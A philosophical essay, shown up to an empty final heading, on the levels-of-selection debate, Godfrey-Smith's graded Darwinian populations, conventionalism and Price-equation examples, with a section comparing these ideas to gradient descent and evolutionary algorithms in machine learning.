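# Graded criteria for units of selection: Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian populations, conventionalism about levels, and optimizing units in machine learning

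## Levels of selection and the question of which one counts

Natural selection changes a population because some members leave more descendants than others and pass on the traits that helped them do so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the faster deer in a herd escape predators more often and leave more offspring on average. Those offspring also tend to run fast, so the herd's average speed rises over the generations. Selection here seems clearly to act on individual deer, but biologists have also proposed that it acts on the genes and cells within each deer and on the group the deer lives in. Bourrat (2021), in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, defines a level of selection as a level of organization at which natural selection occurs. Biologists and philosophers disagree about which levels those are, and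 some doubt that the question has an answer.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Most discussions start from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. The members of a population differ from one another (variation), members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while all three hold.

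The list deliberately omits detail. It does not mention genes, so cultural inheritance would also satisfy it. It does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The list also does not require organisms. Lewontin observed that if "population" replaces "individual", the same three principles describe how one population increases its share of a species relative to other populations. The substitution also works for species, communities and molecules.

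His examples include selection among RNA molecules in a test tube, with no cell present. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Selection also occurs one level up, among the cells of the body. Tumour cells multiply faster than normal cells and crowd them out, and chemotherapy works by lowering the fitness of cells that divide.

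Selection at different levels can also act in opposite directions. In one strain of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle in the cell fluid multiplies at the expense of the normal one, but a mould with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the abnormal form, while selection among moulds favours the normal one. Lewontin's example of house mice involves three levels. In males with one copy of certain gene variants, more than half of the surviving sperm carry the variant. Animals with two copies die or are sterile. A small population goes extinct if one of the variants that cause sterility displaces every alternative. The three conditions allow selection at several levels at once. According to *What are the 'levels' in levels of selection?*, this requires only that smaller things make up larger ones and that both undergo selection.

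Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists accepted selection above and below the individual organism with almost no direct evidence for it. That complaint is now outdated, since a systematic review, *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), reports a large body of such evidence. But more data may not settle the philosophical dispute, because people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether they show selection on groups or on individuals who happen to live in groups.

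### Fitness and heritability

Fitness, in its simplest sense, is the number of offspring an individual actually leaves, which biologists call realized fitness. Many philosophers prefer the expected number. An organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected fitness of five, though it will never leave five. Expected fitness lets us distinguish selection from drift, which is change through accidents of survival and reproduction. Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose graded scheme is the main subject here, regards expected fitness as optional. He argues in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* that a biologist who recognizes only realized fitness need not give up natural selection.

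Counting offspring can also mislead when generations differ in length. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two. Type A splits after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves two offspring, so counting offspring gives both types the same fitness. But type A multiplies by 2 each day and type B by √2 (about 1.41), so A soon outnumbers B. In such a population, fitness has to mean a rate of increase over time.

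Heritability measures how far differences between parents reappear as differences between their offspring. It is written *h*² and is the slope of the straight line that best fits offspring averages for a trait plotted against their parents' values. If *z* is a parent's value and *z*′ is the average value of its offspring, then *h*² = Cov(*z*, *z*′) / Var(*z*), the covariance of the two divided by the variance among parents.

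The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives an example with two asexual parents. One has size 0.75 and leaves three offspring, whose sizes average 0.85. The other has size 1 and leaves four, averaging 0.90. The parents differ by 0.25 and their offspring's averages by 0.05, so the heritability, measured as the slope of offspring size on parent size, is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The parents' mean size is 0.875, and the next generation would have had the same mean if both had left equal numbers of offspring. Because the larger parent left more, selection raises the mean to about 0.879. With a heritability of 1, and each family averaging exactly its parent's size, the mean would have risen to about 0.893, an increase five times as large. With a heritability of zero, the larger parent's extra offspring would have made no difference to the mean.

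In his 1970 wording, Lewontin required fitness itself to be heritable, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, height is heritable, and height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. Average height has still increased. Lewontin's later versions therefore require only that traits be heritable.

Even the improved list does not guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which twelve individuals differ in a trait such as wealth. The richer ones have more offspring, and heritability is 0.74, but offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. The two tendencies cancel exactly, so the new generation has the same composition as the old. Godfrey-Smith concludes that no short recipe can both cover every case of natural selection and predict change reliably. He also advises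 against drawing sharp borders around the category, and describes a range from paradigm cases to partial ones that deserve the name less and less. His graded scheme, published two years later, builds on that idea.

### Replicators and interactors

A rival to this classical recipe starts from copying. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that selection needs replicators, things that get copied, and that successful replicators last a long time in the form of copies, multiply quickly and copy accurately. Genes fit this description, but a sexually reproducing animal doesn't, because its particular combination of genes breaks up when it reproduces. Dawkins therefore classed organisms as mere "vehicles" for their genes. The philosopher David Hull gave this second role more weight and used the term "interactor" for something that interacts with its environment as a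 cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In the herd of deer, the genes are the replicators and the deer are the interactors, so anyone who asks for "the" unit of selection has to say which role they mean. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, credited Hull with clearing up much confusion but denied that selection strictly needs replicators. Heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation, so offspring need not be exact copies. In the example of the two asexual parents, five of the seven offspring differ in size from their parent. Godfrey-Smith later rejected the two-role analysis altogether, because Lewontin's conditions involve only one kind of thing, the members of a population, and apply equally to genes, organisms and groups. Defenders of replicators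 can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that imperfect inheritance amounts to a kind of mutation mixed in with selection, and that the replicator account describes what selection would do by itself.

### Three answers to "which level?"

Some of the disagreement over levels of selection arises because people are answering different questions. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd distinguishes four: which things interact with the environment as wholes ("interactors"), which get copied, which evolve adaptations, and which ultimately benefit. A group might be an interactor without having any adaptation of its own. But separating the questions does not end the disagreement, because one can still ask whether there is a fact about the level at which selection acts in any single case.

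Realists hold that there is a fact about which level of selection counts, regardless of the interests of the person describing the case. Bourrat defends this view and proposes identifying the genuine levels by whether they contain functional units.

Conventionalists answer that no fact settles which level counts, and that one description is better than another only if it is more useful. Their case draws on the mathematical point that selection at several levels can be described equally well as selection among individuals alone. *Moving Past Conventionalism About Multilevel Selection* concedes this point but argues for a different view.

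In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith answers that the things at a given level can form a Darwinian population, a collection able to change by natural selection, to a greater or lesser degree. He places each population on several scales, and as the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains, cases on these scales range from paradigm to marginal.

Biologists already had the raw material for a graded answer. A table in the Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) rates genes high on variation and turnover and very high on fidelity of inheritance. Individual organisms also rate high on variation and turnover but low on fidelity, and species have very low turnover. Such a scheme does not clearly favour the realist, since each score could be a matter of fact even if how much weight to give it is not.

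### The same question in machine learning

Machine learning produces programs by adjusting them against data or a test, whereas older methods relied on rules a programmer wrote by hand. Two ways of adjusting programs matter for the comparison with biology.

Gradient descent works on one neural network. A network is in effect a very long formula that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of the dots in a photograph, into output numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers known as weights, of which a large network has billions. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. The computer runs some examples through the network and measures the error in the output. It then calculates, for every weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient.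 Each weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a toy network has a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1, the error is 4 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 and the error falls to 2.56. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3. Real training repeats this step many times, changing all the weights together, and each new set of weights overwrites the last.

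An evolutionary algorithm keeps many candidates at once. It might begin with a hundred random designs for an aerial, or a hundred small networks, each written as a string of numbers. The computer tests and scores every candidate, without needing to calculate a slope. It copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes splicing two of them together, discards most of the rest, and tests the new batch. The programmer has built in variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Programmers call the score "fitness", but they use the word differently from biologists. The score determines how many copies a candidate gets, whereas realized fitness in biology is the number of offspring.

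Gradient descent is harder to classify. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes processes in which successful variants spread by reproducing from those in which a central mechanism retains them. His example of central retention is trial-and-error learning, in which the brain registers an action's good result and produces similar actions later, without the action itself reproducing. Gradient descent looks closer to this than to biological evolution, and it is even further from evolution than learning is, since in its basic form it calculates which way to move instead of trying out rival variants.

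Both methods can produce systems whose parts are well suited to a task, which raises the question of which unit the training was optimizing. The candidates include a single weight, a group of weights that together perform some function, the whole network and, where there is one, the population. Biologists face a question of the same form, because in both cases small things make up larger ones and a complete record of the changes exists at the lowest level, in gene frequencies or in the values of the weights. Dawkins and his allies took the genetic record to show that selection acts on genes. Their critics replied that gene frequencies track evolution without explaining it, because it is usually whole organisms that live or die. A similar reply applies to the claim that training optimizes each weight, since the error used to adjust a weight is an error in the whole network's output. The parallel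 is imperfect because a gene variant competes with the alternative variants that other members of the population carry at the same place on the chromosome, whereas a weight in a single network has only its own previous value as an alternative.

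## The case that the choice of level is a convention

The conventionalist case is easiest to follow in the evolution of altruism. In biology, an altruist is an organism that raises the fitness of others while lowering its own. Defenders of group selection explain the spread of altruism by pointing out that groups with many altruists outproduce groups with few. Conventionalists reply that calculating the change from the fitness of individuals always gives the same result as calculating it from the fitness of groups.

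### One population described twice

Suppose half the individuals in a large population are altruists and half are selfish. They live in pairs, reproduce asexually and die, and their offspring then form new pairs. Every individual has a baseline of 10 offspring. An altruist gives its partner 5 extra offspring and loses 1 of its own. Altruists tend to pair with each other, so 40% of pairs contain two altruists, 20% are mixed and 40% contain two selfish individuals.

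| Pair | Share of pairs | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish member | Pair's total | Altruists among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two altruists | 40% | 14 | – | 28 | 100% |
| Mixed | 20% | 9 | 15 | 24 | 37.5% |
| Two selfish | 40% | – | 10 | 20 | 0% |

The individual calculation averages offspring number over all individuals of the same type. Four in five altruists live with another altruist and have 14 offspring each, and the rest have a selfish partner and 9 offspring each, so the altruists' mean is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 9 = 13. The mean for selfish individuals is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. The population mean is 12, so the altruists' share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 13/12, or about 0.542. The calculation doesn't use group fitness and treats a partner as part of an individual's surroundings, like the climate or the food supply.

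The group calculation uses an equation from the theorist George Price. Let *p* be the fraction of altruists in a pair, *W* the pair's mean number of offspring per member, and *w̄* the mean for the whole population. The change in the altruists' share of the population is then

Cov(*W*, *p*) / *w̄* + E(*W* × Δ*p*) / *w̄*

The covariance measures the tendency of pairs with more altruists to have more offspring, which is selection between groups. The other term averages the change in the altruists' share within each pair, weighted by the pair's output, which is selection within groups. Here *W* is 14, 12 and 10 for the three kinds of pair, and the covariance is 0.8, which gives +0.067 when divided by 12. Only the mixed pairs change internally, from 50% altruists to 37.5%, and they contribute 0.2 × 12 × (−0.125) / 12 = −0.025. The total is +0.042, as before. According to Lehtonen, Price's work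 provides a basis for both theories of group selection and kin selection theory, which explains altruism by the relatedness of those who give and receive help.

Altruists do better than selfish individuals overall, even though the altruist does worse than its partner in every mixed pair. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and Sober (2024), in *Units of Selection*, treats it as the key to how selection can favour altruism. The reversal depends on how individuals are paired. If the same individuals paired at random, half of all pairs would be mixed. Altruists would then average 11.5 offspring against 12.5 for selfish individuals, and their share would fall to about 0.479. Price's equation would give +0.042 between pairs and −0.063 within them, which again matches the individual calculation.

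### Why the two calculations always agree

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, gave a general proof. They consider individuals of two types, A and B, that form groups of size *n*. A biologist who prefers the individual description lists the expected offspring of an A in a group containing *i* A's, written α*ᵢ*, and of a B in the same group, written β*ᵢ*. A biologist who prefers the group description lists the group's total output, π*ᵢ*, and the fraction of that output that consists of A's, φ*ᵢ*. For mixed groups, each list converts into the other:

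π*ᵢ* = *i*α*ᵢ* + (*n* − *i*)β*ᵢ*  and  φ*ᵢ* = *i*α*ᵢ* / π*ᵢ*

α*ᵢ* = φ*ᵢ*π*ᵢ* / *i*  and  β*ᵢ* = (1 − φ*ᵢ*)π*ᵢ* / (*n* − *i*)

In the mixed pairs above, fitnesses of 9 and 15 give a total of 24 and an altruist share of 0.375, and the two fitnesses can be calculated from that total and share, so both descriptions contain the same information. To predict whether altruism will rise or fall, a biologist using either description must also know how common each kind of group is, because with the fitnesses in the table, altruism rises under one pattern of pairing and falls under another. Predicting more than one generation ahead also requires knowing the rule by which new groups form.

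This result is about models and does not by itself establish conventionalism. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith ask only how models with group fitnesses relate to models without them, and they expressly decline to judge whether group selection is a causal force. Concluding that no fact settles the level of selection requires a philosophical argument.

### The supervenience argument

The philosopher Sober, a long-standing critic of conventionalism, reconstructs that argument in an earlier article, *Realism, Conventionalism, and Causal Decomposition in Units of Selection* (2011). The argument rests on supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second. The argument runs roughly as follows.

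1. The properties of a group supervene on the properties of its members and the relations among them.
2. Fitness is no exception, since a group's output is the sum of its members' outputs.
3. Anyone who knows how each type of individual fares in each kind of group, and how common each kind of group is, can therefore work out every change that a group-level description predicts.
4. So a biologist can redescribe any case of group selection as selection among individuals and lose nothing.
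5. Since both descriptions fit every observation, no fact makes one of them correct, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

The first three steps are hard to deny, but supervenience works in only one direction. The outputs of two partners determine the pair's total, whereas a total of 24 could come from 9 and 15 or from 12 and 12. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith can translate in both directions only because their group-level description also records how the members share the output. Supervenience alone would show at most that group fitness is redundant, which would favour the individual level rather than make the choice arbitrary.

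An organism's fitness depends on its cells and genes just as a group's depends on its members, so anyone who uses this argument to explain away group selection should be ready to explain away selection among organisms too. Some philosophers accept that consequence.

### The same argument about genes

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher argued that the choice of level is a convention in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They were answering an objection from Sober and Lewontin's *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) about genes whose effect depends on which other genes are present. The standard example is the sickle-cell variant of a human gene. A person with one copy has some protection against malaria, and a person with two copies has a severe blood disease. Sober and Lewontin concluded that the variant's own fitness is only a by-product of arithmetic, because selection acts on the combination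 of two genes.

Sterelny and Kitcher replied that the other gene is part of the environment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people with two ordinary copies pass on 8 gene copies, people with one of each pass on 10, and people with two sickle-cell copies pass on 2. A sickle-cell gene then passes on 5 copies of itself when paired with an ordinary gene, but only 1 when paired with another sickle-cell gene. An ordinary gene passes on 4 copies when paired with its own kind and 5 when paired with a sickle-cell gene. When the sickle-cell gene is rare, nearly all its copies are paired with ordinary genes, so it spreads because each passes on 5 copies while most ordinary genes pass on 4. When it is common, most of its copies are paired with each other and pass on only 1, so it declines. The gene-level account therefore predicts that both variants will persist, as the whole-organism account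 does. Sterelny and Kitcher hold that such a gene-level account is always available, and that biologists who recognize that several accounts are equally adequate can stop arguing over the real unit of selection.

Waters (1991), in *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, rejects two realist assumptions behind the objection. The first is that each selection process has exactly one correct account of which selective forces operate and at which level each acts. The second is that a factor causes an outcome only if it makes the outcome more likely in some circumstances and less likely in none. The sickle-cell gene fails this test because its effect on fitness changes sign. The test is also a problem for realists themselves. Thick fur helps an animal in a cold winter and harms it in a hot summer, so if the test were applied strictly, thick fur could not be a cause of fitness in a species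 that lives through both.

These arguments have met strong resistance. In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) denies that Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters can give independent causal accounts at the level of the gene, or that accepting gene-level descriptions would dissolve the dispute. The invented numbers above show part of the difficulty, since the figure of 5 copies for a sickle-cell gene came from halving the 10 that its carrier passes on. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008) argue in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation* that the gene-level model takes its fitness values from the level of the genotype, the combination of genes in an organism.

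Lloyd and colleagues also show that gene frequencies can leave out information a biologist needs. If a quarter of the plants in a population have genotype AA, half have Aa and a quarter have aa, these proportions stay the same under random mating without selection. If every plant fertilizes itself instead, the share of Aa plants halves each generation, to a quarter, then an eighth, and eventually almost nothing. Half the genes are A in every generation in both cases, so gene frequencies alone would not distinguish them. Gene frequencies can also be insufficient under selection on fertility, when the number of offspring depends on which genotypes mate, because the fitness then belongs to the mating pair.

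This is a serious problem for the version of the equivalence claim that requires only gene frequencies and average gene fitnesses. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith also require the frequency of every kind of group, and in this case the groups are genotypes. A gene-level description that includes those frequencies does distinguish the self-fertilizing plants from the others. The complaint about borrowed values still applies, but it does not consistently favour the higher level. In the example of the altruists, a field biologist would probably count each individual's offspring and add the counts to get the pair's fitness.

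### Sober's reply

Sober's own objection is that the two sides mean different things by "individual selection". When conventionalists attribute the spread of altruism to individual selection, they mean that altruists average more offspring than selfish individuals across the population, 13 against 11. Realists such as Sober use the term only for fitness differences among members of the same group. In the example's mixed pairs, the altruist has 9 offspring and its partner has 15, so it is also true that individual selection in the realists' sense opposes altruism.

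On the conventionalist's definition, individual selection occurs whenever one type outreproduces another, so the term carries no information about groups. On Sober's, there are definite answers to two further questions: whether groups differ in fitness and whether individuals differ in fitness within groups. The answers depend on how individuals are paired. If every pair were mixed, each would have 24 offspring, so there would be no selection between pairs, and altruists would fall from 0.5 to 0.375 of the population in one generation. If no pair were mixed, there would be no selection within pairs, and altruists would rise to about 0.583. A conventionalist could call both cases individual selection, but selection would still be within pairs in the first case and between pairs in the second.

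This seems a good answer to the fourth and fifth steps of the supervenience argument. A redescription that leaves out the word "group" does not make the variation among groups disappear, and it cannot show that there is no fact about it. But the reply does not establish that variation between groups always amounts to selection *on* groups. Suppose fast runners have more offspring than slow ones, and nobody's partner matters. Pairs of fast runners will still outproduce pairs of slow ones, and this will appear in Price's equation as selection between pairs. This is one reason some biologists prefer a second way to divide the same total.

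Sober also admits that conventionalism is right about some cases. One involves the sex ratio of insects whose young mate inside the nest before the daughters leave to found new nests. If a single mother founds each nest, she does best to produce mostly daughters and only enough sons to fertilize them. One can say that selection among nests favours the surplus of daughters, or that selection among mothers does. The two descriptions don't differ on any fact, because the nest has no second mother to compare her with, and its success in producing daughters for the next generation is her own success. If two mothers share a nest, one who produces more sons can gain matings with the other's daughters, even though the nest sends out fewer founders. Selection within nests then works against selection between them.

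### Gestalt-switching pluralism

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith draw a milder conclusion from their equations than the conventionalists do. They recommend that biologists learn to switch between the two descriptions, as people do between the two figures in an ambiguous drawing, and call this "gestalt-switching pluralism". Earlier pluralists suggested choosing whichever description suited the case, but Kerr and Godfrey-Smith think it usually helps to use both on a single case, because each makes certain facts easier to see.

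The pairs of altruists illustrate this. The group description makes it obvious that altruism benefits the pair, because total output rises from 20 to 24 to 28 as altruists replace selfish members. The individual description makes it obvious why altruism fails under random pairing. With a selfish partner, a selfish individual has 10 offspring and an altruist has 9. With an altruistic partner, the figures are 15 and 14, so selfishness is better by one offspring in either case. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith prove that when selfishness is better with every possible set of companions, it will take over any population that forms its groups at random.

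Their most elaborate example is the brain worm, a parasite of sheep and cows that passes through a snail and then an ant. One larva may form a cyst in the ant's brain and die there. The ant then climbs to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it with the other larvae inside. In a simplified model, each snail takes in three parasites at random, each parasite doubles, and an ant eats all six. If none of the six is an altruist, each has a 10% chance of reaching the next host. If at least one is, a single altruist dies and the other five larvae reach it.

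In the group description, ants with an altruist deliver 5 larvae on average and ants without one deliver 0.6, which explains why the sacrifice is worthwhile. The individual description quickly shows that neither type will eliminate the other. A rare altruist shares its ant with its own copy, so each of the two has a 50% chance of surviving, compared with 10% for a typical selfish larva, and altruism spreads. When nearly all larvae are altruists, an altruist survives five times in six but a selfish larva always survives, so selfishness spreads.

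### Populations with neighbours but no groups

Some populations allow only one description, so switching is impossible. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) imagines individuals on a grid like a chessboard. Each affects the fitness of the four neighbours that share an edge with its square. Altruism can evolve here for the same reason as among the pairs. If altruists tend to be next to each other, they receive most of the benefits that altruists provide. Godfrey-Smith thinks several theorists are mistaken to describe such cases as a contest between selection within groups and selection between them, because the population contains no groups.

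Dividing a population into groups requires a relation that sorts its members without overlap. If Ann is in the same group as Bob, and Bob is in the same group as Carol, then Ann must be in the same group as Carol. The relation "affects the fitness of" meets this requirement among the pairs. It fails on the grid, where an individual affects its neighbour and that neighbour affects the next one along, but the first and third do not affect each other. Counting such chains as a connection would put the entire population into a single group, with no other group to compete against.

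Another option is to place every individual at the centre of its own cross-shaped group of five. There would then be as many groups as individuals, and each individual's offspring would count towards five different groups. The groups would also correspond poorly to causal influences. An individual on the arm of a cross has four neighbours, and three of them lie outside that cross, so most of what determines its contribution to the group comes from non-members. Godfrey-Smith allows that such a formal description may be possible, but he regards it as highly artificial. He also notes that Price's equation, when biologists use it to separate levels, requires dividing the population into groups that do not overlap.

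Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, apply Price's equation to populations spread out in space. They separate selection within local areas from selection among those areas without needing group boundaries. The biologist freely chooses the size of the areas. The method measures how selection changes with spatial scale, but it does not identify bounded groups that compete and reproduce, so Godfrey-Smith's objection to treating neighbourhoods as higher-level units still stands.

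Godfrey-Smith's limit also undermines a strong form of conventionalism, on which the choice of description is always free. In some cases, the pattern of interaction among individuals rules out describing the population in terms of groups. Treating other individuals as part of the environment, however, works for the grid as well as for the pairs. Where bounded groups do exist, Godfrey-Smith keeps the pluralism of 2002 and accepts both descriptions. He is therefore partly a pluralist himself, and he did not design his graded scheme to pick out the one true level of selection. His condition for describing a population in terms of groups already allows for degrees, because he requires only that the division into groups be approximately clean. A population whose groups overlap slightly can still qualify, but the grid does not come close.

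## Scoring a population: heredity, variation, competition, continuity and intrinsic differences

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith applies this graded approach to natural selection as a whole. He scores populations on several features instead of testing them against a checklist, because he had found that every short checklist fails in some cases.

### Where checklists fail

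Biologists often read Lewontin's three conditions as a recipe for change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith shows that such recipes suit only populations with a convenient structure. Counting offspring measures fitness well if all members breed at the same time and then die, as basil plants and many insects do. People have children at different ages, so a human population has no separate successive generations for a biologist to compare.

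This is why variants that differ only in how fast they breed, like the two types that split after one day and after two, cause trouble. To predict which will spread, a biologist needs each type's daily rate of increase, λ, which solves

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ *l*(*x*) *m*(*x*)

Here *l*(*x*) is the probability of surviving to age *x*, *m*(*x*) is the number of offspring an individual has at age *x*, and the sum runs over all ages. The fast type has its two offspring at age one, so 1 = 2/λ and λ = 2. The slow type has them at age two, so 1 = 2/λ² and λ = √2. But the equation assumes asexual reproduction. In a sexual population, matings between other types can also produce a given type, so its own survival and breeding do not determine how fast it spreads.

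Heredity causes a different problem, because a population as a whole can meet the recipe's conditions without changing. In a hypothetical population of six asexual individuals, three have a height of 1 and three have a height of 2. Five of them leave one offspring each, of their own height. The sixth, which is tall, leaves four tall offspring and three short ones. Tall individuals have more offspring on average, and heritability is about 0.86, yet the next generation is again half tall and half short. This happens because the one tall individual with many offspring is also the one that passes on its height unreliably. Adding qualifications to the recipe would cover such cases but make it less predictive.

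### Minimal, paradigm and marginal populations

Godfrey-Smith's alternative starts from a loose category, the Darwinian population, which includes minimal, paradigm and marginal cases. A minimal case has variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, so selection can occur, though its effects may be limited. A paradigm case can also evolve complex new adaptations. A marginal case only partly meets the basic conditions. Wolf packs are an example, because when a pack divides it is hard to say whether the pack has reproduced or only the wolves in it.

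Kim Sterelny, who had earlier defended gene-level accounts with Kitcher, discusses the scheme in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on the book with replies by Godfrey-Smith. He thinks one merit of the scheme is that nobody has to decide whether wolf packs pass some threshold for reproduction. It also allows for change, since a population of packs could be marginal at one time, minimal later and eventually a paradigm case.

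The difference between minimal and paradigm cases depends on what selection can explain. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants as given and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains how a population came to contain a variant at all. The botanist Hugo de Vries argued in the early 1900s that selection could provide only distribution explanations, comparing it to a sieve that removes things but cannot make them.

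Godfrey-Smith replies that selection changes what mutation is likely to produce. Suppose some animals need only one more mutation to develop an eye, and this mutation occurs in one of every ten million of their births. If together they have ten young per generation, the eye can be expected to take about a million generations to appear. If selection has made them so common that they have ten million young per generation, it can be expected about once a generation. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how selection can help explain the origin of the eye without causing any mutation. Selection cannot produce something so complex without mutation, but it raises the otherwise minute chance that mutation will do so.

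Paradigm populations can repeat this process many times, with each new variant becoming the background for the next. Godfrey-Smith proposes five features that affect whether a population can do so, and scores each from 0 to 1. He describes the list as incomplete and the scores as rough. When critics ask how to measure them, he accepts ratings of high, intermediate and low.

### Heredity and variation

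H is the fidelity of heredity. If it is near 0, offspring do not particularly resemble their parents, and selection has no lasting effect. If it is higher but still low, copying errors may destroy adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, and the earliest self-copying molecules had to avoid it.

A rough calculation shows how copying errors can overwhelm selection. Suppose a molecule copies each of its units correctly 99% of the time and makes ten copies of itself for every one that a rival makes. If it is 100 units long, about 37% of its copies are exact, which gives it 3.7 exact copies to the rival's one, and selection can preserve it. If it is 1,000 units long, fewer than one copy in 20,000 is exact, and selection cannot preserve it even though it makes ten times as many copies as its rival.

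Bacteria have an H (fidelity of heredity) close to 1 because their offspring are nearly exact copies. But H can be too high. If copying were perfect, an asexual population would have no source of new variants, and evolution would stop once selection had sorted the existing ones.

Sterelny suspects that high fidelity always depends on replication, either directly or through something that evolved by replication. Complex adaptations accumulate through small improvements, which last only if organisms pass them on accurately. Godfrey-Smith had imagined organisms that break down their genes after developing and rebuild them from proteins just before reproducing, so that no unbroken chain of gene copies links parent to offspring. Sterelny replies that such organisms are probably biochemically impossible, as Godfrey-Smith accepts. Sterelny suggests stipulating that a high H requires replication.

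V is the abundance of variation. An orchard whose trees all grew from cuttings of a single tree scores near 0, and selection has almost no differences to act on until mutations occur. A large wild population that reproduces sexually scores high. V is related to H, because the copying errors that lower H also create new variation.

### Competition for reproduction

The third score, α, measures how much one member's reproductive success reduces that of the others. On an island with a fixed number of nesting sites, each site that one pair of birds takes is unavailable to other pairs, so α is near 1. α was much lower among the first rabbits in Australia. As their numbers grew rapidly, the fittest multiplied fastest, but many of the less fit multiplied too.

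Selection doesn't need a high α. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in surplus broth, so α is low, but the faster-growing strain still increases its share. Competition matters more for origin explanations, which depend on how many individuals carry a useful variant, not just on their share of the population. Where space or food is limited, a successful variant grows in number at the expense of the others and may replace them completely. If it does, every later mutation arises in an individual that already has the improvement. Without competition, the older types remain, and many new mutations arise in individuals that lack the improvement.

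Godfrey-Smith also uses α to decide what counts as one population. Sterelny gives the example of possums on two hills in Canberra, Black Mountain and Mount Ainslie. Part of the city lies between the hills, and the two groups rarely meet. An exceptionally fit possum on one hill has little effect on the prospects of possums on the other, so it is unclear whether the two groups form a single population.

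Sterelny objects that α cannot represent chains of competition. A tree in a large forest competes with its neighbours, which compete with theirs, but it has a negligible effect on a tree a kilometre away. The pattern resembles Godfrey-Smith's example of individuals on a grid, who affect their neighbours without forming groups. A single α for the forest would not distinguish strong competition between neighbours from weak competition among all the trees. Sterelny therefore treats α as a placeholder for a better account of how populations hold together. Godfrey-Smith had already acknowledged that α was a first attempt, and he does not discuss the forest in his symposium reply.

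Matthewson develops the criterion in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), where he agrees that reproductive competition is a core feature of paradigm populations but argues that something else is needed. He borrows from the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability, which concerns how far organisms can take one another's place in an ecological role or share genes through mating. Mussels and barnacles on a rocky shore, for example, compete for space and can reduce each other's reproduction, yet few biologists would put them in one population. Requiring exchangeability would help to keep them apart. It would not obviously solve the problem of the forest, since two distant trees of the same species may be alike in every relevant way and still not compete.

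### Continuity

C stands for continuity, the smoothness of the fitness landscape. Each point on this landscape represents a combination of traits, and its height represents the fitness of an organism with those traits. A small change in an organism makes a small difference to its fitness when C is near 1, but can make an enormous difference when C is near 0.

Selection favors variants that are fitter now, so it tends to move a population uphill on the fitness landscape from wherever it is. On a rugged landscape, the population will probably stop at a low peak, because reaching a higher one would mean first becoming less fit. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's model of the evolution of the eye assumes a smooth landscape, in which each small gain in sharpness of vision brings a small gain in fitness. If slightly sharper vision had lowered fitness, selection would have removed the improvement.

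O'Connor (2012), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book of the same title, doubts that one number can describe a fitness landscape. She compares a population whose landscape is moderately smooth everywhere with one whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. The two could have the same average but would evolve differently, because changes in traits don't affect fitness on flat ground, and a population is likely to get stuck on rugged ground. Replacing the number with "high" or "low" does not help, because neither word clearly fits one landscape better than the other. Adding more scores would help, but the scheme would lose much of the simplicity that makes it useful. Her objection is serious for anyone who wants to calculate with C. It matters less if the scheme is used as she recommends, as a broad framework for thinking about why only some populations evolve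 adaptations.

### Intrinsic differences

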